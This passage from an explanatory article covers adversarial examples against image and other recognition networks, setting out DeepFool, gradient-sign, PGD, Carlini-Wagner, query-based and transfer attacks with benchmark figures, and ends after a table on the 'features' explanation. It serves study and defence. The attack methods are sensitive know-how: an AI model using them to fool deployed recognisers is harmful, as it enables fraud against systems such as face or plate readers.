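# Deep networks for images, speech and biological data: how accurate they are, and why small input changes become a security concern in use

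## Recognition systems, how they are scored, and what an adversarial change is

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network trained on enough labelled photographs can name what a new photograph shows, and one trained on recordings and their transcripts can transcribe new speech. Biologists use similar networks to predict what a gene does or what shape a protein takes. A *recogniser* is any trained network that turns an input (an image, a sound, a sequence) into a label, a transcript or some other prediction.

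Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, presented *DeepFool* at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. They credit deep networks with the best pattern-recognition results in several fields, including bioinformatics, speech and computer vision, but say that the same networks make errors when someone adds a very small and often invisible change to the input. They add that a change computed for one network seems to mislead others as well, and that this "can actually become a real concern from a security point of view".

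The concern in that sentence is about weaknesses that networks share, and the paper presents it as a possibility. Its experiments cover only image networks and involve no attacker or product. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the concern extends to speech and biological data and that a wrong label could lead to a harmed system.

As evidence of this success, they cited two works on vision and two on speech. The vision works were a 2010 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across a picture, and a 2012 paper in which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton applied such a network to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In speech, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues wrote in 2011 about training large neural language models, which estimate how likely each word is to come next. In *Deep Neural Networks for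 Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues replaced the component of a conventional system that matches short slices of sound to units of speech with a deep network. On Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the words spoken) fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. The older method needed 2,000 hours, and several passes over each recording, to reach 18.6%.

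The bioinformatics papers are further from what most people would call recognition. In *Deep Autoencoder Neural Networks for Gene Ontology Annotation Predictions*, Chicco, Sadowski and Baldi (2014) used a table with a row for each gene, a column for each possible function, and a mark wherever biologists had recorded that the gene has the function. Many marks are missing. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row in a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt row had a strong value where the original had no mark, they treated it as a suggestion that the gene has that function. Using July 2009 records for cattle and red junglefowl, they took the 100 strongest suggestions on each of six datasets and counted how many had entered the database by March 2013. Between 30 and 52 had done so, compared with 16 to 33 for the best rival method on each dataset.

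Spencer, Eickholt and Cheng (2014), in *A Deep Learning Network Approach to ab initio Protein Secondary Structure Prediction*, predicted whether each stretch of a protein chain forms a helix, an extended strand or neither. Accuracy on this task had stalled at around 80%. Their method runs two networks in sequence, and the second takes the first one's predictions as additional input. A later paper on the same task, *Improving prediction of secondary structure, local backbone angles, and solvent accessible surface*, reports accuracy slightly above 80% for this and similar methods.

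### Layers, gradients and test scores

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, for instance one brightness value per pixel. Its first layer consists of many units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve. In the notation of Hinton and colleagues, unit $j$ computes

$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i y_i w_{ij}, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}},$$

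where the $y_i$ are the outputs of the layer below, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the constant. The results become the input of the next layer. Without the curve, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum and the extra layers would add nothing. "Deep" means more than one such layer between input and output; the Switchboard network had seven, with 2,048 units in each.

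The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability.

Training needs a number for how bad an answer was. The usual cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example just given the cost is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The *gradient* of the cost is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the cost would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step against its slope,

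$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} - s\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{ij}},$$

with $C$ for the cost and $s$ for the step size, and repeats this over small random batches of examples, often for millions of steps. A procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one sweep from the output back towards the input.

The same calculation can also give a slope for every pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples. Someone trying to cause a mistake can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

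A network with enough weights can also overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Researchers therefore score it on a *test set* of examples that they kept out of training. They usually keep back another set for choosing settings such as the number of units, because a test set used for those choices no longer gives an unbiased score. Chicco and colleagues chose their settings on a tenth of the 2009 records and scored the result on the records that arrived later. A recogniser's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right.

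The "state of the art" is the best score reported on a shared test set. A system can hold that score and still make many errors. On YouTube audio, the deep network of Hinton and colleagues had a word error rate of 47.6%, against 52.3% for the older system. GoogLeNet, the more accurate of the two ImageNet networks in the DeepFool paper, mislabelled 31.3% of its held-out photographs.

### Ordinary error and worst-case error

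A test score estimates how often a recogniser will be wrong on inputs that arrive by chance from the same source as the test examples. Write $f$ for the recogniser, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source. The *ordinary error* is

$$E_{\text{ordinary}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the aim of training roughly as finding weights that minimise the average loss over $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody has all of $\mathcal{D}$, so in practice one minimises the average loss over the training examples and hopes that the two averages are close. Deep networks have done very well by this measure, but an average over $\mathcal{D}$ does not account for an opponent who chooses the input.

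An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change $r$ that someone has computed in order to make the recogniser err, and the altered input $x+r$ is an *adversarial example*. "Small" needs a measure, which mathematicians call a *norm*. The L2 norm is the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}$, and the L-infinity norm is its largest single entry. They can disagree badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 10,000 pixels of an image by 0.01 and turning one pixel from black to white both have an L2 norm of 1, while their L-infinity norms are 0.01 and 1. The largest change that the rules allow the attacker, in a stated norm, is the *perturbation budget*, $\varepsilon$. The *worst-case error* is then

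$$E_{\text{worst}}(f,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{some } r \text{ with } \lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+r)\neq y\big].$$

The definition makes sense only if the budget is small enough that $y$ remains the correct label after the change. Because $r$ may be zero, the worst-case error is never lower than the ordinary error.

Robustness is harder to measure than ordinary error because nobody can try every change $r$. Researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the recogniser still gets right. A better attack may later lower this figure, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

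Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approached the matter from the other side. They left the budget open and looked for the smallest change that alters the network's answer:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)\neq f(x).$$

A correctly labelled input counts towards the worst-case error once the budget reaches its $\Delta(x)$, so the two formulations carry much the same information.

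The worst-case error can be much higher than the ordinary error. Suppose that the correct label of a picture depends on an object in the middle, and not on three background pixels that are each black or white with equal chance. Suppose also that the recogniser is wrong only when all three pixels are the same colour. This happens in two of the eight patterns, so the ordinary error is 25%. Each of the other six patterns is one pixel away from all black or all white, so an attacker who may flip a single pixel can always cause a mistake, and the worst-case error is 100%.

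The gap between ordinary and worst-case error widens with more background pixels. Hamming codes, from the theory of error-correcting codes, provide sets of bad patterns that become rarer as pixels are added, while every other pattern remains one pixel away from a bad one. With seven pixels, 16 of the 128 patterns are bad, or 12.5%. With 1,023 pixels, one pattern in 1,024 is bad, so the ordinary error is just under 0.1%, but the worst-case error is still 100%. Random testing would not reveal the problem, because flipping one background pixel at random leaves the error rate at one in 1,024. Nobody builds recognisers this way, and the example proves only that a recogniser can have an excellent test score even if every image can be misclassified by changing at most one background pixel. Whether real networks are anything like this is an empirical question.

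### The discovery of 2013

Deliberate evasion of learned classifiers was known by 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues observed that spammers could beat simple spam filters by inserting innocent words. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the more surprising result that the best image networks of the day failed under changes a person could hardly see, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried. Krizhevsky's ImageNet network labelled one set of pictures correctly before the changes and labelled them all "ostrich" afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel runs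 from 0 to 1.

Their most informative measurements come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split the training images into two halves and trained two small networks, A and B, on the first half and a third, C, on the second. A and B had different layer sizes, and C had the same layer sizes as A. They then computed adversarial changes to the test digits against A and showed the altered digits to all three networks. They measured the size of a change as the root-mean-square shift per pixel.

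| Test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| With random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| With changes computed on A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| With random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| With changes computed on A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

In the column for A, which is close to a real-life case of the pixel example, random noise barely changes the error, but a computed change of about the same size raises it to 100%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe this contrast as general. They say that most networks in practical use withstand a great deal of random noise, but that virtually any input has a small change that will mislead them.

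The other two columns are about *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to mislead another. *DeepFool* cites this evidence when it raises security as a concern, but the evidence is weaker than a quick reading of either paper suggests. At the smallest size that defeats A, the changes raise C's error only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When enlarged, they raise it to 43%. Noise of size 0.1 has almost no effect, which shows that the direction of the change is responsible. These were small networks on an easy task, so the percentages themselves are a poor guide to larger systems.

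Szegedy and colleagues found the result hard to reconcile with good test scores. They speculated that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that they rarely appear in a test set, yet so densely spread that there is one near almost every test case, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They did not know how often such inputs occur.

### Opponents, and the difference between unreliable and insecure

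Whether a worst-case error matters depends on who might exploit it and how. Security engineers write this down as a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

Attacks on recognisers differ most in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, as Szegedy and colleagues could for network A. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. A black-box attacker can use transfer by preparing adversarial examples on a *surrogate model* they hold and trying them on the target. Network A served as a surrogate for B and C. Without transfer, a company could protect a recogniser to a fair degree by keeping its weights secret and limiting how many inputs each user may send.

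A *targeted* attack aims at one chosen wrong output, such as "ostrich", while an *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong output. Targeted attacks are harder but usually more useful to a criminal, who gains a lot if a face recogniser takes him for the account's owner but little if it takes him for a random stranger. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable.

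The attacker's abilities are the hardest part to capture in a formula. The budget $\varepsilon$ describes an attacker who can change each pixel separately but must keep the change small. A person holding a printed sign up to a camera has much less control over the pixels and may have no reason to keep the change small.

A flaw in a recognition network is a *reliability fault* when chance triggers it and a *security fault* when an opponent seeks it out. For example, a car park's barrier might read number plates and misread one in a thousand. If the misreadings are random, the operator refunds a few drivers a week and may decide that a better camera is not worth the money. If a driver learns to cause the misreading, that driver parks free every day and can tell others how. The flaw may be identical in both cases, but the cost of random misreadings depends on the ordinary error, while the cost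 of deliberate ones depends on the worst-case error and on what the trick is worth to the people who know it.

Engineers often guard against random faults by duplication, but this can also fail against an opponent. Networks A and B are each wrong on about 2% of unaltered digits, so if their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.04%. On digits altered by the enlarged changes computed against A alone, both are wrong on 98%. Training the second network on different data helps, but A and C are still both wrong on 43%.

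## How a misleading change to the input is computed

The smallest misleading change $\Delta(x)$ is a property of one image. To describe a whole classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide it by the length of the image and average over the data:

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\Delta(x)}{\lVert x\rVert_2}\right].$$

If this average robustness is 0.01, a change one hundredth the length of the image vector is typically enough to alter the label. There is no known formula for $\Delta(x)$ in a deep network, so the accuracy of this figure depends on the method used to approximate it. DeepFool bases its approximation on a simpler case that can be solved exactly.

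### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes that outputs the sign of $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$. The points where $f(x)=0$ form its *decision boundary*, which is a straight line if the input is two numbers and a flat surface if it is more. A change $r$ reaches the boundary when $w\cdot r = -f(x)$. The product $w\cdot r$ can never be larger in size than $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert r\rVert_2$, so $r$ must be at least $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_2$ long. It is exactly that long when it points straight along $w$, which gives

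$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

With $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,4)$, the output is $9+16-5=20$ and $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ is 25. The smallest change is therefore $-\tfrac{20}{25}(3,4)=(-2.4,-3.2)$, which has length 4. It moves the input to $(0.6,0.8)$, where $f$ is zero.

The best-known alternative to this projection limits the largest single entry of the change and ignores its length. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method. They replace the network's cost $J$ near the image with a straight-line approximation. Each pixel then adds to the cost in proportion to its own slope, so an attacker who may move every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by moving all of them the full distance, each in the direction that raises the cost:

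$$r = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

In the example, lowering both coordinates by $\varepsilon$ lowers $f$ by $7\varepsilon$, so the attacker needs to lower each by $20/7$, or about 2.86. The Euclidean length of this change is about 4.04, slightly more than that of DeepFool's change, which is the shortest possible. Its largest entry is the smallest possible, at 2.86 against DeepFool's 3.2.

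The two lengths can be much further apart in a real image. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 pixels have any appreciable influence on $f$, all equally. The sign method changes the other 9,900 by the same amount as those 100, so its total change is ten times as long as the shortest one.

The main advantage of the sign method is that it needs only one backpropagation pass. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on the MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a one-layer classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This $\varepsilon$ is large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

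### DeepFool on a real network

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so one projection will usually miss it. DeepFool repeats the linear calculation instead. At the current point $x_i$ the algorithm computes the output and its gradient, treats the network as if it were linear with that gradient, and takes the exact step for the linear version:

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1}=x_i+r_i.$$

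The algorithm stops once the label changes and returns the sum of all its steps. With a single input number, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For $f(x)=x^2-4$, starting at 3, the steps lead to 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001. These values approach the boundary at 2 but never cross it, so the label would never change. The published algorithm therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, which in this example moves the input past the boundary to about 1.98.

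With many classes, there is a boundary between the current label and every other label. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not be that of the class with the second-highest score. For example, if one class trails by 2 points and the gap closes by 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is 2 units away. A class that trails by 3 points is only 1 unit away if its gap closes by 3 points per unit.

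The procedure is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may not reach the true minimum. Each step relies on slopes measured at one point, and a boundary that looks far away from there may curve back towards the image. The change DeepFool returns does alter the label, so the true $\Delta(x)$ is at most the size of that change.

On GoogLeNet with ImageNet images, DeepFool's average relative perturbation was 0.0019, which means the change was about one five-hundredth of the image's length as a vector. The fast gradient sign method's average was 0.047, about 25 times as large, but it took 80 milliseconds per image compared with DeepFool's 800. The earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues found changes almost as small as DeepFool's on the networks where both ran, but it was far slower. On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it took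 over 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1.

The factor of 25 somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. For the sign method, the experimenters used one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so images that were easy to fool received a much larger change than they needed. They also compared the changes by length, although the sign method minimises the largest entry. When they compared largest entries instead, on four smaller networks, DeepFool's advantage was a factor of about two to three. All these networks are more than ten years old, and the figures are of historical interest only.

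### Stronger attacks with the weights in hand

Most later work fixes the budget in advance and looks for the change within it that raises the cost most. The standard tool is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017. It applies the sign method many times with a small step $\alpha$ and, after each step, pulls the image back inside the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big).$$

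In the L-infinity norm, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel to within the budget $\varepsilon$ of its original value. If a pixel began at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers run it from several such points because a single run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

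Recomputing the gradient after each small step makes an attack much stronger. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with a budget of 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The network misclassified 49.2% of the images after one full-size sign step and 99.6% after ten small steps within the same budget. Testing with only the single step would have put its robust accuracy at about 51%, when the real figure is close to zero.

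The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, returns to the search for the smallest change. It turns the requirement that the label must change into a penalty and minimises

$$\lVert r\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{k\neq t} Z_k(x+r) - Z_t(x+r),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_k$ is the score of class $k$ before softmax, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which that label should win. The penalty uses scores because the probabilities of a very confident network sit so close to 0 and 1 that their slopes nearly vanish. The constant $c$ sets the price of failure, and the attack searches for the lowest value that works. In the example with $f(x)=20$, treat $f$ as the lead of the current label over $t$ and set $\kappa$ to zero. At $c=1$ the cheapest compromise is a change of length 2.5, which leaves $f$ at 7.5 and the label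 as it was. Any $c$ above 1.6 gives length 4, the same answer as the projection. On a deep network the minimisation has no such formula and may take thousands of gradient steps.

All of these methods have settings, and a badly chosen setting makes a network look safer than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released *AutoAttack* in 2020 so that testers would not have to choose the settings themselves. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. The third looks for the smallest change by projecting onto a linearised boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against networks whose gradients are useless or misleading. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks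 fail.

Such caution is needed because every failed attack counts as a success for the network. The DeepFool paper gives an example, in which a network was trained further on sign-method examples, an early form of the defence called adversarial training. The gain in robustness looked larger when measured with the sign method than with DeepFool, and the sign method did not reveal that robustness had fallen after the first round of training. The gap between weak and strong attacks persists on modern defended networks, though it can be modest. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) attacked 100 images that one of the most robust public CIFAR-10 networks classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255. The one-step sign method fooled the network on 13 images and PGD on 18.

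### Attacks through queries

An attacker without the weights cannot run backpropagation. But if the system returns a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient for one pixel value by changing it slightly, sending the image again and seeing how the scores change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such values, so estimating the complete gradient would take about 150,000 queries for a single step of the attack. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box methods, ZOO was one of the first attacks to rely on queries.

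Later attacks avoid most of those queries because they need only a change that works, not an accurate gradient. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set, adds or subtracts it, and keeps the result if the model's score for the correct class falls. Square Attack does the same with coloured squares of varying size. RIBA, proposed by Krone and colleagues, fits a very small network to the results of past queries and uses it to predict which changes will work well. Between queries, the attacker's computer improves the proposed change 120 times.

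All three methods were tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The targets were Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others.

| Attack | Target | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
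| SimBA | Inception-v3 | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Square Attack | Inception-v3 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| RIBA | Inception-v3 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| SimBA | ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| Square Attack | ViT-B/16 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | ViT-B/16 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

These attacks are untargeted, and the averages exclude failed runs. If every failed SimBA run on Inception-v3 used all 10,000 of its queries, the average over all images was about 2,850. The medians are far below the averages because a few images require many more queries than the rest. On the hardest 5% of images for each method, Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries and RIBA 2,069. Even so, Square Attack succeeded on half the photographs within 31 queries on Inception-v3. A limit on queries per user would have to be very strict to prevent this, at least if the system reveals its scores.

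Many systems return only a label. The attacker then has no slope to measure, since the answer stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe how attackers recover a usable number by measuring distance. For a direction $v$, let

$$g(v) = \min\{\,s>0 : f(x+s\,v)\neq y\,\}$$

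be the distance at which the label changes. A binary search finds it: try a point halfway, see whether the label has changed, and halve the interval accordingly. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. The attack then becomes a search for the direction with the smallest $g$. A method called Sign-OPT typically tries 200 random nudges to the direction, records only whether each one brings the boundary closer or pushes it away, and combines the 200 answers into an improved direction. RayS considers only directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount up or down. It flips the sign of whole blocks of pixels, keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks.

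Other methods start with an image that the network already misclassifies. Boundary Attack, the first prominent label-only attack, moves such an image along the boundary towards the original while keeping the label wrong. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that HopSkipJump does this more efficiently by using random samples to estimate which direction is perpendicular to the boundary.

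Liu and colleagues prove that, given enough queries, searches like RayS find a direction close to the one the fast gradient sign method would use. For purely random directions, their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which would make the attack impractical. In practice an attacker can manage with much less. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which getting the sign right for the 20% to 30% of pixels with the steepest slopes was enough for success rates above 70%.

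An attacker who sees only the model's predicted labels still needs many queries to make it output a chosen label. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) tests one such method, SVM-OPT, against the convolutional network Inception-v4 on ImageNet. The average L2 distance from the original image was 79.8 after 1,000 queries, 28.8 after 10,000 and 18.8 after 20,000. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, those distances correspond to typical shifts of about 15%, 6% and 4% of the brightness range per pixel. An attacker who also wants the change to go unnoticed may have to send tens of thousands of nearly identical images, which an operator could well spot.

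### Attacks by transfer

An attacker who relies on transfer does all the computing on the surrogate model and sends the target only the finished image. The method works only if a change made for the surrogate also misleads the target, and much of the work is in finding changes that mislead other networks too.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how easily this goes wrong. Its main surrogate is ResNet-50, and the success rate is the share of altered images that the target mislabels. In the table, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

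| Attack (budget 16/255) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten sign steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, on four surrogates at once | (surrogate) | (surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Targeted: Logit | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
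| Targeted: L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

The ten-step attack almost always succeeded against ResNet-50 itself, but its changes transfer worse than those from one crude step. The extra steps fit the change to peculiarities of the surrogate, much as a network can overfit its training examples, and the remedies are similar. Momentum averages each gradient with the earlier ones, so that erratic directions cancel. Attacking several surrogates at once, by combining their outputs, favours changes that work on all of them. Using four convolutional surrogates more than doubled the success rate on both transformers. OPS, the strongest untargeted method in the benchmark, gathers gradients over many random transformations and small shifts of the image. L2T learns which transformations to apply as the attack proceeds. Such methods need no queries, but they take more computation because each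 step uses many gradients instead of one.

These rates can overstate transfer because the formula also counts images that the target would have mislabelled without any attack, so part of the 7.5% on ViT may be ordinary error. In the same benchmark, an adversarially trained network mislabelled about 40% of images under nearly all the weaker attacks, which also looks more like ordinary error than transfer. Targeted attacks avoid this problem because a network rarely outputs the attacker's chosen label by accident. Against the adversarially trained network, almost all targeted attacks succeeded on fewer than 1% of images, but OPS succeeded on 45%.

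Transfer also depends on the choice of models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts only images that every model labels correctly before the attack, and warns that the usual test with a single ResNet-50 surrogate can overestimate real transfer. Transfer is not symmetrical either. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), changes computed on Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than changes computed on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may therefore pick a surrogate whose changes transfer poorly.

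It is less clear whether a robust surrogate is a better one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 32 pairs of surrogate and target on 2,000 ImageNet images and found that examples made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy more than examples made on ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their robustness under AutoAttack and found no consistent relation between robustness and how well their examples transferred, with correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. The two results are compatible, because some adversarial training may help a surrogate even if, among defended networks, the most robust is no better than the median.

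An attacker can also combine the approaches, using a surrogate to suggest promising directions and queries to correct them. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks under common conditions. The best query attacks used a surrogate, both when the attacker could see the model's scores and when only labels were available. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports targeted success on 93.71% of ImageNet images against DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, with an average of 2.12 queries, and on 64.05% against DeiT-Base, a transformer, with about 60. These results come from the method's own developers, and the query counts leave out the most demanding step, which is training a separate attack model beforehand for 100 passes through the data. That training makes much more sense for altering thousands of images than for altering one.

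## Why accurate networks can be misled by small changes

Researchers have proposed several causes for the gap between ordinary and worst-case error, but none is generally accepted. The proposed causes include the network's arithmetic, the training images, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of data or weights, and the way a network stores what it has learned. Most of these explanations are compatible with one another. Researchers also disagree about whether more accurate networks will be harder to mislead.

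### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can mislead networks because networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a recogniser's score is $w\cdot x$, with $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$. A sign-method change, which moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attacker, raises the score by $\varepsilon mn$. Each value still moves by only $\varepsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with the number of input values.

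Take a 224 by 224 colour image, with its 150,528 values, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The coordinated change then raises the score by $150{,}528\,m/255$, or about $590m$. If coin tosses decide the signs instead, most of the effects cancel. The average effect is zero and its typical size, for weights of equal magnitude, is

$$\varepsilon m\sqrt{n} = \frac{388\,m}{255} \approx 1.5m.$$

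The two changes have the same length and the same largest entry, yet the coordinated one has 388 times the effect. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor is still about 310.

Experiments with noise fit this sum. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, but a network still classified about half correctly. With computed changes one sixteenth of that size, it classified none correctly. Training on random noise does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on digits with random noise misclassified 86.2% of sign-method examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

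A network does not have to be deep, or even trained, for small changes to mislead it. A one-layer classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them after the images were altered with the fast gradient sign method. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient also misleads networks with random weights.

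But the way small changes add up across pixels cannot alone explain why a trained classifier is fragile, because real differences between classes add up too. If cats and dogs differed by 0.1 in every value, always in the direction of the weights, their scores would differ by $0.1mn$, about 25 times the shift an attacker can cause by changing each value by 1/255. A linear classifier is fragile only if its weights line up poorly with the large, visible differences between the classes, and the linear account does not explain why they would.

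It is also doubtful that deep networks are linear enough for the linear explanation to hold. Many of them divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its sign-method version lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more boundaries than a line in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since neighbouring regions can have almost the same slopes. The ResNet-50 results in the previous section are stronger evidence. If the loss were linear over the allowed changes, a single sign step would already be the best attack, but ten smaller steps succeeded about twice as often. Near-linearity explains why a single step works at all, and curvature accounts for much of the additional success of the smaller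 steps.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training images. They call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a *feature*. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

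$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+r)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the correct label. If images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, the network will learn them along with features such as an animal's ears and tail. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns to mislead the network.

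To test this, the researchers took each training image, picked a target class, and added a small change that made an ordinary network output that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with obvious dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

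| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

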